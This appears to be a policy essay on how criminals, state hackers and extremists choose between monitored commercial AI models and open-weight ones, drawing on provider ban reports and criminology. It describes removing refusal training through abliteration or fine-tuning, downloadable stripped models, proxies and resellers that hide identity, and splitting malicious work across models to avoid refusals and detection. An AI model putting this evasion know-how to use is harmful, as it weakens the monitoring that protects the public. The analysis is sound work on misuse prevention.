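# What shapes whether malicious actors choose monitored commercial AI models or open-weight ones

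## How people get access to AI models, and what providers can see

Criminals, spies and violent extremists use the same general-purpose AI models as everyone else, mainly large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run models on their own servers, log what users ask, and close the accounts of people who break their rules. Other developers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish models that anyone can download for free and run at home without any company seeing the requests. Many offenders still use the models that companies host, and the companies keep finding and banning them, although downloadable models would seem to suit them better.

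Offenders can use more than one model. Since 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published reports on the accounts it bans. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that offenders increasingly appeared to use several models together. One propaganda operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for video models outside OpenAI. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) made the same observation about a Chinese influence operator. These reports cover only people whom OpenAI caught on its own service, so they cannot show how many offenders never use it. But they do suggest that some offenders choose a model for each task. This matters for displacement, the movement of blocked offenders to another place or tool, because a banned user who already works with several models can easily switch to another.

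### Closed and open-weight models

A trained model consists largely of its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, used to turn a request into an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so people can use the model only through services the developer controls or licenses. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and change the model.

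The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access levels. Some closed models are used only inside the company that built them. Others take requests through a single application or from outside software, and a few developers let customers retrain a model to some degree on the company's servers. The most open developers publish training code and data along with the weights. Most open-weight developers release only the weights, often under licence conditions, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for these models. Licence conditions constrain businesses far more than fraudsters, so the release of the weights is what matters for misuse. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

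### Six routes to a model

People can send requests to a model that runs on someone else's servers (hosted use) or run an open-weight model on hardware they control (local use). No provider sees the requests in local use. Open-weight models can also be hosted.

| Route | Who can see the requests | Who can cut off access | Skill, hardware and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account with a closed provider | The provider | The provider | No special skill or hardware; free, or a subscription or charge per use |
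| Someone else's account, or a reseller | The provider, though under another name; also the reseller, if requests pass through its servers | The provider, the account's owner or the reseller | Little skill; a fee, and some risk of fraud by the seller |
| Open-weight model on its developer's servers | The developer | The developer, for that account only | As for a closed provider, often at a lower price |
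| The same model on a third party's servers | The host | The host, though the user can take the same model elsewhere | Similar; some hosts expect users to write a little code |
| Local use | No provider | Nobody, once the user has a copy | Some technical skill; a laptop for small models, a costly server for the largest |
| A criminal service built on any of these | The service's operator, and any provider or host behind it | The operator, or the provider or host behind it | Almost no skill; a fee, and trust in a criminal |

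The provider can read a user's requests on both of the first two routes, but on the second it may have the wrong name, payment card and location for that user. OpenAI (2025) traced a set of accounts used to write malware to what it judged to be a single Russian-language operator, who ran several of them at once and connected through proxies, intermediary computers that hide where a connection starts. Resellers sell access to commercial models, sometimes through stolen or fraudulent accounts. They offer a similar way for people to hide their identity and location if they cannot arrange it themselves.

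The third and fourth routes get overlooked because it is easy to assume that "open-weight" means "unobserved". The developers of leading open-weight models sell hosted access to them at low prices. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), priced a long simulated cyberattack of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At the developers' advertised rates, it would cost about $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Third parties also sell hosted access. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a commercial host that offers 144 models, including well-known closed models and open-weight models altered to stop them refusing requests.

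Any such host can log what comes in and close accounts. Each host sets its own policy on whether to do so, and customers have no easy way to check a promise of privacy. Even prompts typed into a program on a user's own laptop may go to a data centre. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed AI servers, points out that Ollama, a popular free program for running models at home, can also pass requests to models in the cloud.

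Running a model on one's own computer avoids this, but large models need expensive hardware. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defences against the removal of safeguards. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights would fill about 377 gigabytes, while a top gaming graphics card holds around 32. Most people who run their own models therefore run much smaller ones. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security firm SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, with the internet-scanning company Censys, examined some 175,000 computers running Ollama that their owners had left open to outsiders. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and four-bit formats made up 72% of the compression formats observed. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 gigabytes in that form, which an ordinary laptop can handle. The open-weight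 models that come close to the best closed ones in tests are therefore rarely ones an offender could run privately at home.

People whose own computers can't run a large model can rent a bigger machine, but this again involves a company. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet almost daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses with an exposed copy of Ollama. The five networks with the largest shares all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. SentinelLABS found 56% of hosts on telecom networks, including home internet providers, under one classification, but only 32% under another. The two studies differ partly because Xu and colleagues gave more weight to addresses that stayed online for longer, which favours rented servers. Both studies covered only machines that were open to the internet, and neither identified which users were criminals. Still, much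 so-called self-hosting clearly takes place on rented machines. A hosting company does not ordinarily read its customers' requests to a model, but it usually has their payment details and can switch the machine off.

SentinelLABS warned that attackers can also send work to other people's exposed machines, where the owner pays for the electricity and no provider checks for abuse.

Customers of a criminal service don't have to make these technical decisions. The service may resell access to a closed model or run an altered open-weight one, and the customer may not know which. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended altered models, and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious. Of all 1,643 projects, 110 mentioned a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where using a model takes no more skill than sending a message. The customer's requests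 go through an operator who may keep them and who may later be arrested.

### What a closed provider can do

Safeguards, a provider's measures against misuse, work at different stages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles violent threats. OpenAI first trains the model to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. Separate automatic systems then scan what users write and how they behave, using tools that range from lists of blocked terms to other AI models. When these systems flag an account, trained staff review the surrounding conversation and patterns over time, because a message that looks harmless alone may be concerning when read with others. If the reviewers find a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. It notifies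 the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

Authorities can also obtain logs by requesting them. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, governments made 620 requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies in the first half of 2026. In the same period, the company sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material. OpenAI makes referrals to police on its own initiative far less often, with over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline for that figure, so it is hard to tell whether it reflects more danger, closer monitoring or a lower threshold for referral.

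A provider can detect and ban a dangerous user without keeping that person off its service or alerting the police, as happened before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Police alleged that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's systems had detected the suspect's account in June 2025, and staff had reviewed and banned it. They did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. Writing to the Canadian government, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) disclosed that the suspect had also used a second account, which the company discovered only after the suspect's name became public. O'Leary wrote that the company had since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police and would now refer the first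 account. An offender weighing the risks could see in this episode both a chance of being detected and a chance of returning unnoticed after a ban.

A closed provider can also change a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot recall.

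### What ends when the weights are public

AISI explains that monitoring, automatic filters and account bans all depend on control over access, so a developer cannot apply them universally once the weights are public. Nor can it check the identity of everyone who uses the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone running the model can leave it switched off. Patches reach only users who choose to install them.

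Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, so users who download the weights get that training too and can alter it. They can train the model further on examples in which it complies, or edit the internal pattern that produces refusals, a technique known as abliteration. The result is a stripped model, which no longer refuses harmful requests. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2024 *Public Safety* chapter on open-weight models cited an experiment that removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. People also get round refusals in closed models by wording requests cleverly, but the provider can watch those attempts and respond to them.

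Few offenders need to strip a model themselves. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, 10a Labs counted 3,471 stripped models published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies in formats that suit ordinary computers. These are counts of entries on the site, some of which may hold the same weights. Output rose from about 89 new stripped models a month to about 338 after a tool automated the work in late 2025. Bengio and colleagues consider takedowns a significant barrier to many casual users, but takedowns do little to stop determined users. An account that published 936 of the compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but other accounts and sites carry repackaged models of the same kind.

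A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can choose to restore some of the lost safeguards by filtering, logging and banning as a closed provider does. Its bans are less effective, however, because a banned user can find the same model at another host. A user banned by a closed provider has to get back in under another identity or use a different model.

### The kinds of actor

How much access and monitoring matter depends on the type of user. Fraudsters and other profit-driven criminals want output that earns more than it costs, and many work in organised businesses. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling schemes, and to impersonate law enforcement. OpenAI began investigating after WhatsApp passed on a lead from the group's activity on its service.

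State-linked hackers, who work for a government or in its interest, have more money and technical skill than most other offenders, but they are not always careful. OpenAI reported in *Cyber Operation* (2025) that it had banned accounts whose activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups and fitted Chinese intelligence needs. At least one account had reportedly been opened with an email address that also sent phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files.

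Hacktivists attack computer systems for a political cause, usually in loose groups and often for publicity. Terrorist organisations have some hierarchy and produce propaganda, and one careless member can expose others. Lone attackers, such as the Tumbler Ridge suspect, plan violence without an organisation behind them. They may have no technical help and may not consider that someone could be monitoring their chatbot use.

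Offenders tend to stay with monitored services, and makers of sexual abuse imagery are the clearest exception. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such material with AI, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

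## How an attacker weighs one model against another

A closed model is usually more capable and easier to start using, while a model stripped of its safeguards and run on the offender's own computer avoids refusals and monitoring. Criminologists have studied choices like this for decades. Their theory helps explain why two offenders with the same options might choose differently, and how much harm safeguards prevent when some of the people they stop go elsewhere.

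### Offenders as decision-makers

In the reissued *The Reasoning Criminal*, Cornish and Clarke (2017) set out criminology's rational choice perspective, which assumes that offenders commit crimes to benefit themselves and make decisions to that end, though sometimes crude ones. Limited time, ability and information restrict how rational those decisions can be.

Cornish and Clarke wanted researchers to study each kind of crime separately, because crimes meet different needs and offenders work with different information. They considered even residential burglary too broad a category, since burglars in middle-class suburbs and burglars in public housing differ in their motives and methods. By the same reasoning, fraudsters' preferences among AI models are not a reliable guide to which models a person planning a shooting will use.

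They also separated decisions about taking up a type of crime, which can stretch over a long time, from decisions during a particular offence, which are quicker and depend mostly on the immediate situation. Both kinds arise with AI. Buying hardware and learning to run a private model takes planning, but anyone with an app already open can ask it one more question without planning to. A person who believes that private models are safer may therefore still put an incriminating question to a monitored one.

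### A formula for the choice

Economists have a more exact version of the theory. Pogarsky, Roche and Pickett (2018), in *Offender Decision-Making in Criminology*, trace it to a 1968 model by the economist Gary Becker, in which a person should offend if

p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y) > U(status quo)

Here p is the chance of detection and punishment, Y is the gain from the crime, f is the punishment, and U converts money, prison and everything else into a common scale of satisfaction. If every extra dollar is worth the same to the offender, the left side reduces to Y − p·f, the gain minus the expected punishment.

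The same reasoning gives the value to an offender of using a particular model for a task:

V = q·B − c − d·L

- q is the chance that the task succeeds with that model, after allowing for refusals
- B is what success is worth to the offender
- c is the cost in money and set-up effort
- d is the chance of detection, as the offender perceives it
- L is the loss if detection happens

An example with two hypothetical offenders shows how the formula works. Suppose a closed model gives each of them a 30% chance of success and costs $200, while a local open-weight model gives a 20% chance, costs $800 and carries no perceived risk of detection. Real values vary with the task and the model.

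One offender is a fraudster who stands to make $10,000. The fraudster sees a 10% chance that the provider will notice, which would mean losing an account that costs $50 to replace. The closed model is worth 3,000 − 200 − 5, or $2,795, and the local one 2,000 − 800, or $1,200, so the fraudster picks the closed model. More monitoring would not change that choice, because even certain detection would take only $50 off the closed model's value. Refusals would change it only if they cut the chance of success from 30% to about 14%.

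The other offender is plotting an attack, values success at the equivalent of $50,000 and would count arrest as a loss of $200,000. For the plotter the local model is worth $9,200, and the closed one is worth 14,800 − 200,000·d. The closed model comes out ahead only while the perceived chance of detection stays below 2.8%. At the 10% that the fraudster shrugged off, its value to the plotter is −$5,200, which is worse than abandoning the plot. (Like Becker's model, the formula lets offenders keep their gains after detection. If an arrest would also stop the attack, the threshold drops slightly, to 2.6%.)

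The fraudster and the plotter face the same company and the same rules, but if detected, the fraudster is banned and has to open a new account, while the plotter could spend years in prison. Monitoring should therefore drive away the people with the most to lose, but by itself have little effect on those who can simply open another account.

The plotter's threshold is the closed model's advantage in success and cost, divided by the loss from detection, so it shrinks as open-weight models improve. If the local model also gave a 30% chance of success, a perceived detection risk of 0.3% would be enough to make the plotter switch. The fraudster would still prefer the closed model, which would be worth $2,795 compared with $2,200 for the local model, because of the local model's set-up cost. The local model would be worth more, by $5, only if that cost also fell to $200.

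Setting up an open-weight model is much harder for some people than for others. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposed describing the people who might misuse such a model by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. People in the lowest tier of technical skill can only write prompts in existing interfaces. Running one's own model requires the next tier of skill, and altering its weights requires two tiers above that. The lowest tier for money is under $1,000, and the shortest time horizon is under 24 hours. Someone in the lowest tier for skill, money and time would struggle to run anything beyond a small model, even if they wanted to avoid monitoring.

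Attackers can save some work by downloading models whose safeguards have already been removed, but they still have to pay to run the largest ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the risk from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Their report, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, was published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and describes only highly motivated users as a concern.

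Zhang's attributes all describe what an actor can do. They leave out how likely the actor thinks detection is and how much the actor has to lose, the two factors that decide the plotter's choice in the example. Developers' own descriptions of actors are often even less detailed. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that some profiled actors in detail while others included no profile at all. The coding company Magic imagined a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published nothing of the kind, although they cannot withdraw a model if they misjudge who will use it.

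### How offenders judge the risk

Offenders act on how likely they think they are to be detected, which may be far from the real likelihood. Apel (2022), in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, reviewed the research and found that people have a general but imperfect idea of the punishments the law allows. They notice changes in enforcement, especially for things they do themselves. Perceived risk affects what people do, but the link can weaken in emotionally or socially charged situations. A person who turns to a chatbot in a rage may not consider that the conversation could be logged.

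Some malicious users act as if no one can see their conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, in which some workers told ChatGPT that they worked on scams. At least one asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. These workers may not have known that OpenAI could see what they wrote, or they may not have minded losing their accounts.

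The formula fits either explanation, with d close to zero in one case and L close to zero in the other. This is a weakness, because outsiders can't observe d or L directly and can pick values after the event that make almost any choice look rational. Cornish and Clarke saw a similar danger in interviews with offenders, where the researcher's questions and the offender's needs can produce a largely fictional account of careful reasoning. They also accepted that expected-utility models such as Becker's fail to capture how offenders think. Studies in their volume found that many robberies were impulsive and unplanned. An impulsive offender is likely to use whatever tool is easiest to access, which for most people is a hosted chatbot.

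Behavioural economists have found that people depart from this calculation in consistent ways. Pogarsky and colleagues report that people give too much weight to very small probabilities. The plotter's threshold of 2.8% falls in that range. A plotter who reads about an arrest that relied on chat logs might treat a real risk of 1% as if it were 5%, and choose a local model even though the formula favours the closed one at the true figure. People also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Someone used to a capable closed model may experience a weaker local one as a loss, which would make the habit of using the closed model harder to break than the formula predicts.

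Pogarsky and colleagues also discuss a study of tax evasion in which Steven Klepper and Daniel Nagin found that people were deterred if they saw any chance of criminal prosecution, but that further increases in that chance made no detectable difference. If AI users behaved the same way, it would matter a great deal whether offenders believed that providers ever go to the police, and much less how often they thought it happened.

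A user who feared arrest but only lost a login may also conclude that the risk is small. Pogarsky and colleagues describe research in Maryland that found a similar pattern among offenders, who were more likely to reoffend the further their sentence fell below the one they had faced. Even if a ban does frighten a user, the effect may fade. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026), which drew on the Pathways to Desistance study and the Denver Youth Survey, found that people raised their estimate of the risk soon after an arrest, but that the effect declined with time. A ban is much milder than an arrest, so there is no reason to expect its effect to last longer.

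Some criminologists doubt that deterrence theory can support predictions of this kind. Mears and Stafford (2026), in *Deterrence*, argue that little is known about how far legal sanctions deter crime, or under what conditions. In their account, a sanction's effect depends on the combination of its certainty, severity and swiftness, and on the rewards of both crime and staying within the law. Severity might matter only once certainty passes some threshold, which a simple product such as d·L cannot represent.

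This criticism undermines the formula's exact thresholds more than its general direction. Pogarsky and colleagues point out that offenders do respond to incentives, for instance when they choose targets. Most of the errors described here, including ignorance of logging, overconfidence, habit and impulse, would keep people on closed models longer than a careful calculation would. An exaggerated fear of small risks would make people leave sooner, but only if they know that someone may be watching.

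### Using several models for one job

Many offenders use more than one model, but the formula compares whole tasks, as though each offender had to choose one. In the cases of state-linked activity that OpenAI reported in October 2025, attackers typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out their schemes, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails, improve malicious software and research what more it could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether the group went ahead with that automation, or with which model.

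The formula explains this behaviour if we apply it to each step separately. Translating a message or fixing ordinary code looks innocent, so a closed model will probably do it well and the attacker sees little risk. A closed model is more likely to refuse an openly malicious step, which lowers q, and the request is more likely to attract attention, which raises d. OpenAI's models refused direct requests for malicious code from the Russian-speaking malware developer described earlier. The developer instead asked for components that also had legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere.

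According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports the user pasted in described teams running open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own systems for monitoring, translation and writing content. OpenAI could not confirm those claims, but it found online posts that matched the campaign, most of which had drawn little or no response.

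The refusal evidently did not stop the campaign. Outsiders can't tell whether it made the campaign worse or slower, because they don't know if the planners turned to another model or did the work themselves. It is more revealing that the user, whose colleagues apparently had private models, still brought sensitive documents to a monitored American service for editing after it had refused to help. Convenience or better writing may have outweighed the risk for that step, or the user may not have considered the risk.

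Open-weight models can also make closed ones easier to misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. These weaknesses would be harder to find using the closed models alone, because the provider controls and monitors access. For an actor with the skill to do this, a local model raises the chance of success with a closed one, which gives the actor more reason to use both than to choose between them.

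### What safeguards achieve when some users move

A provider that blocks an offender prevents all of the harm only if the offender gives up. If the offender moves to an open-weight model, the provider prevents only the difference between the harm done with each. Four quantities are enough for a rough estimate:

- s is the share of harmful attempts that would start on closed models
- b is the share of those attempts that safeguards block or deter
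- m is the share of the blocked attempts that move to open-weight models
- r is the harm an attempt does on an open-weight model, relative to one on a closed model

Without safeguards, total harm is s + (1 − s)·r. Safeguards reduce it by

s·b·(1 − m·r)

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts, with invented values of s = 0.8, b = 0.5, m = 0.6 and r = 0.7. Eighty attempts start on closed models and 20 on open-weight ones. If each attempt does 1 unit of harm on a closed model and 0.7 on an open-weight one, they would do 80 + 14 = 94 units without safeguards. Safeguards stop 40 of the attempts on closed models, but 24 of those move to open-weight models and do 16.8 units of harm there. The safeguards therefore prevent 40 − 16.8 = 23.2 units, or about 25% of the total.

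With s and b unchanged, the result depends on how many people move and how well the alternative works:

| Share of blocked attempts that move (m) | Relative harm on open-weight models (r) | Reduction in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 6% |

The safeguards block half the attempts on closed models in every row, so a provider's count of blocked attempts could look equally good in all of them. Safeguards could increase harm if nearly everybody moved to open models and r rose above 1 because a stripped model let people do things that the closed one would not.

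Rational choice theory gives reasons to expect m to be well below 1 for many offenders. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) introduced the idea of "choice-structuring properties", the opportunities, costs and benefits that attach to each kind of crime. The theory predicts that offenders who can no longer commit one crime will turn to another only if its properties are similar enough. For a blocked AI user, these properties would include the model's ability, its price, the work of setting it up and how readily it answers. A small local model may be good enough for a fraudster who needs fluent messages, but it may not be for a hacker who needs a model to carry out a long series of steps.

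A policing guide, the POP Center's *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*, argues that offenders don't need to commit a fixed number of crimes. If robbery became harder and riskier, bank robbers would commit fewer robberies and have to live on less. Research has found that drug addicts also adapt when supply falls, and may use smaller amounts or less agreeable drugs. Scammers blocked from an AI model might likewise send fewer messages or write worse ones. The argument is weaker for someone set on a single attack, who has no series of crimes to cut back.

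The value of r depends on the capability gap for the task. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing tools already make possible. They consider that risk minimal if the model only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a closed model's safeguards prevent little harm if a freely available model can do the same job, and more if no alternative is nearly as capable.

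Averages can mislead here, because the people who do the most harm may also be the most likely to move. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nine in ten blocked users are petty offenders, half of whom move, and that the tenth does twenty times as much harm as each of them and always moves. If every user counts equally, m is 0.55 and, with the other values from the worked example, harm would fall by about 26%. If users are weighted by the harm they do, m is about 0.84 and harm would fall by 17%. The plotter in the earlier example, who has a great deal to lose and $50,000 to gain, is the kind of person who would move.

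Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, took a different approach to measuring what safeguards achieve. Their model covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected harm in a year is

R = a·D·∫ p(t)·f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t hours of work, and f(t) describes how much time different people are willing to spend. Safeguards enter the model as lost time. A team of paid testers tries to get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long this takes. A separate test estimates how long a banned user would need to get back in. With these delays added, a novice gets less done in the same number of hours and is less likely to succeed. The harm that the assistant adds is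 the value of R with the assistant minus its value without it.

Developers can measure delay in a test, which gives this approach an advantage over trying to estimate what an offender fears, since nobody can measure that directly. But Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed and include no step where a frustrated user switches to another model. They could account for open-weight models by raising their estimate of the harm that would occur without the assistant as those models improved. They call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the simpler formula with s, b, m and r has the same limitations.

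Both calculations also leave out what providers learn from the people they monitor. OpenAI learned of the operation against Takaichi, and of hundreds of staff apparently working on similar ones, because one participant used ChatGPT to edit reports. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes how its investigators linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor they had already banned. Such evidence can lead to arrests or help other companies find the same people, preventing harm that a count of blocked requests would not include. A provider loses some of this evidence when it drives a user away.

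## How terrorist and criminal groups take up new technology

An offender can compare two AI models only after hearing of both and getting both to work. Research on older technologies, from dynamite to small drones, covers this earlier stage, examining which tools violent groups and criminals notice, how long they take to use them well, and who does the work. Most scholars who apply this research to AI expect extremists to use the same products as everyone else. But the research can also support the opposite conclusion, that a model with its safeguards removed, running on their own computer, would suit them better.

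### Which tools spread

In *Power to the People*, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that political violence changes when a new technology coincides with a change in who can use it. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, she distinguishes between closed and open technological revolutions. Nuclear weapons belonged to a closed revolution, in which restrictions kept the technology from the public, while the information revolution was open because ordinary people could easily get its products. Cronin calls the effect of open revolutions on violent groups "lethal empowerment".

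Dynamite is one of her main cases. It had so many commercial uses that production spread around the world, and bombings followed. Bombers used what was already for sale nearby. According to War on the Rocks, the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory.

According to Cronin, the technologies that violent groups find most useful are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable. Maturity rules out most inventions that cause alarm when they are new. These traits fit some recent attacks well. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a study of Islamic State and AI, Broekaert and Clarke apply them to the truck attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. The attacker had scouted the French Quarter with smart glasses and used a peer-to-peer rental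 service, both available to any consumer.

A list of traits can more easily explain a choice afterward than predict it. A review published by the American Physical Society criticized Cronin for not making a strong case that terrorists could carry out the high-technology attacks she warned of.

The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman devised a similar list for methods of attack, with the acronym MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Nobody has tested either list empirically, according to a May 2026 article on generative AI in the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy. The article reduces the two lists to three questions: what the technology can do, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and what effect it has.

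That article draws on affordance theory, which began with the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is something an object or environment lets a person or animal do. A tree can offer food, a lookout or an escape from predators, depending on who is using it. Objects can also have affordances their designers didn't intend. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that the Memopark, a cheap Swiss timer that reminded motorists when their parking would expire, was very reliable in bombs. People can also be mistaken about what a tool does for them, which is called a false affordance. A chatbot that gives a would-be attacker fluent but wrong advice would be an example.

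### Why most groups change slowly

Terrorists rarely invent anything, and the technologies they use are never completely new. *Terrorist Innovation* (Dolnik, 2016) concludes that groups mostly copy and adapt in small steps, even though it counts improvements to existing methods as innovation.

This caution makes sense for organisations that stand to lose a lot if they fail. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the example of a new type of bomb that fails to explode. The group that built it has wasted scarce time and money and embarrassed itself, and its experiments may have exposed it to surveillance. Existing methods also work well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Even the September 11 attacks combined two established methods,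 hijacking and suicide terrorism.

A group that gets hold of a technology also has to learn how to use it. Research on organisational learning separates explicit knowledge, which a manual can contain, from tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. According to Broekaert and Clarke, Brian Jackson showed that terrorists need both, and Michael Kenney showed that they gain much more from experience than from abstract technical knowledge. Groups can lose tacit knowledge when they lose the people who have it. Islamic State made its vehicle bombs more lethal through years of trial and error, but their quality fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had died.

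Groups can also learn from each other. Dass's model of terrorist innovation, as summarised in Small Wars Journal (2026), treats state support and cooperation between groups as critical. It also stresses access to commercial technology and control of territory, which give a group room to experiment.

In *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, Jacob Shapiro pointed out that avoiding detection takes time that a group could otherwise spend planning attacks. A group that sets up a private AI model to avoid monitoring faces the same trade-off, at least until the model is running.

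### Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ignored most of this caution. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties and several foreign offices. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's attempts to make biological weapons. Much of the detail comes from interviews with cult members, some on death row, for CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig.

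The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. In 1990 the cult produced an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. The liquid had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness. The cult still sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, an airport and Japan's parliament, among other places. Nobody appears to have fallen ill. A second programme tried to spread anthrax in 1993 and also caused no known human casualties.

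Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed partly because it lacked tacit knowledge. Its head was not a microbiologist and had little practical experience with bacteria. Danzig said that growing them takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult did make the nerve agent sarin. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the biological failure as evidence that such weapons are much harder to make than many had alleged.

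Fear of detection also hurt the programme. The cult avoided buying bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably because investigators could have traced the purchase, and looked for other sources. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism, and its secrecy may be part of the reason. He also thinks the programme would probably have failed anyway because of its other mistakes. An extremist who avoids a well-known AI service and downloads a stripped model from a stranger similarly gives up a dependable supplier for privacy. A bad choice matters much less in this case, though, because the extremist can delete the model and download another.

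### Islamic State's drones

Islamic State bought small commercial drones that already worked and modified them, and its programme became dangerous within months. In October 2016 an explosive hidden inside one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. In January 2017 the group released a video with nearly a dozen examples of its quadcopters dropping munitions fairly accurately. The American general Raymond Thomas later described a day early that year when 70 drones flew, up to 12 of them overhead at once, and the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped.

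The Islamic State built up its drone fleet quickly, and Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018) set out to explain how. Two Bangladeshi brothers seem to have shaped the programme, using companies in the United Kingdom, Bangladesh and Spain, according to VICE's *How the Islamic State Gets Its Drones*, which draws on Rassler's report. The group also ran the programme in an organised way. Researchers obtained 21 internal documents from Mosul that covered its management, purchases and home-made modifications, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program*.

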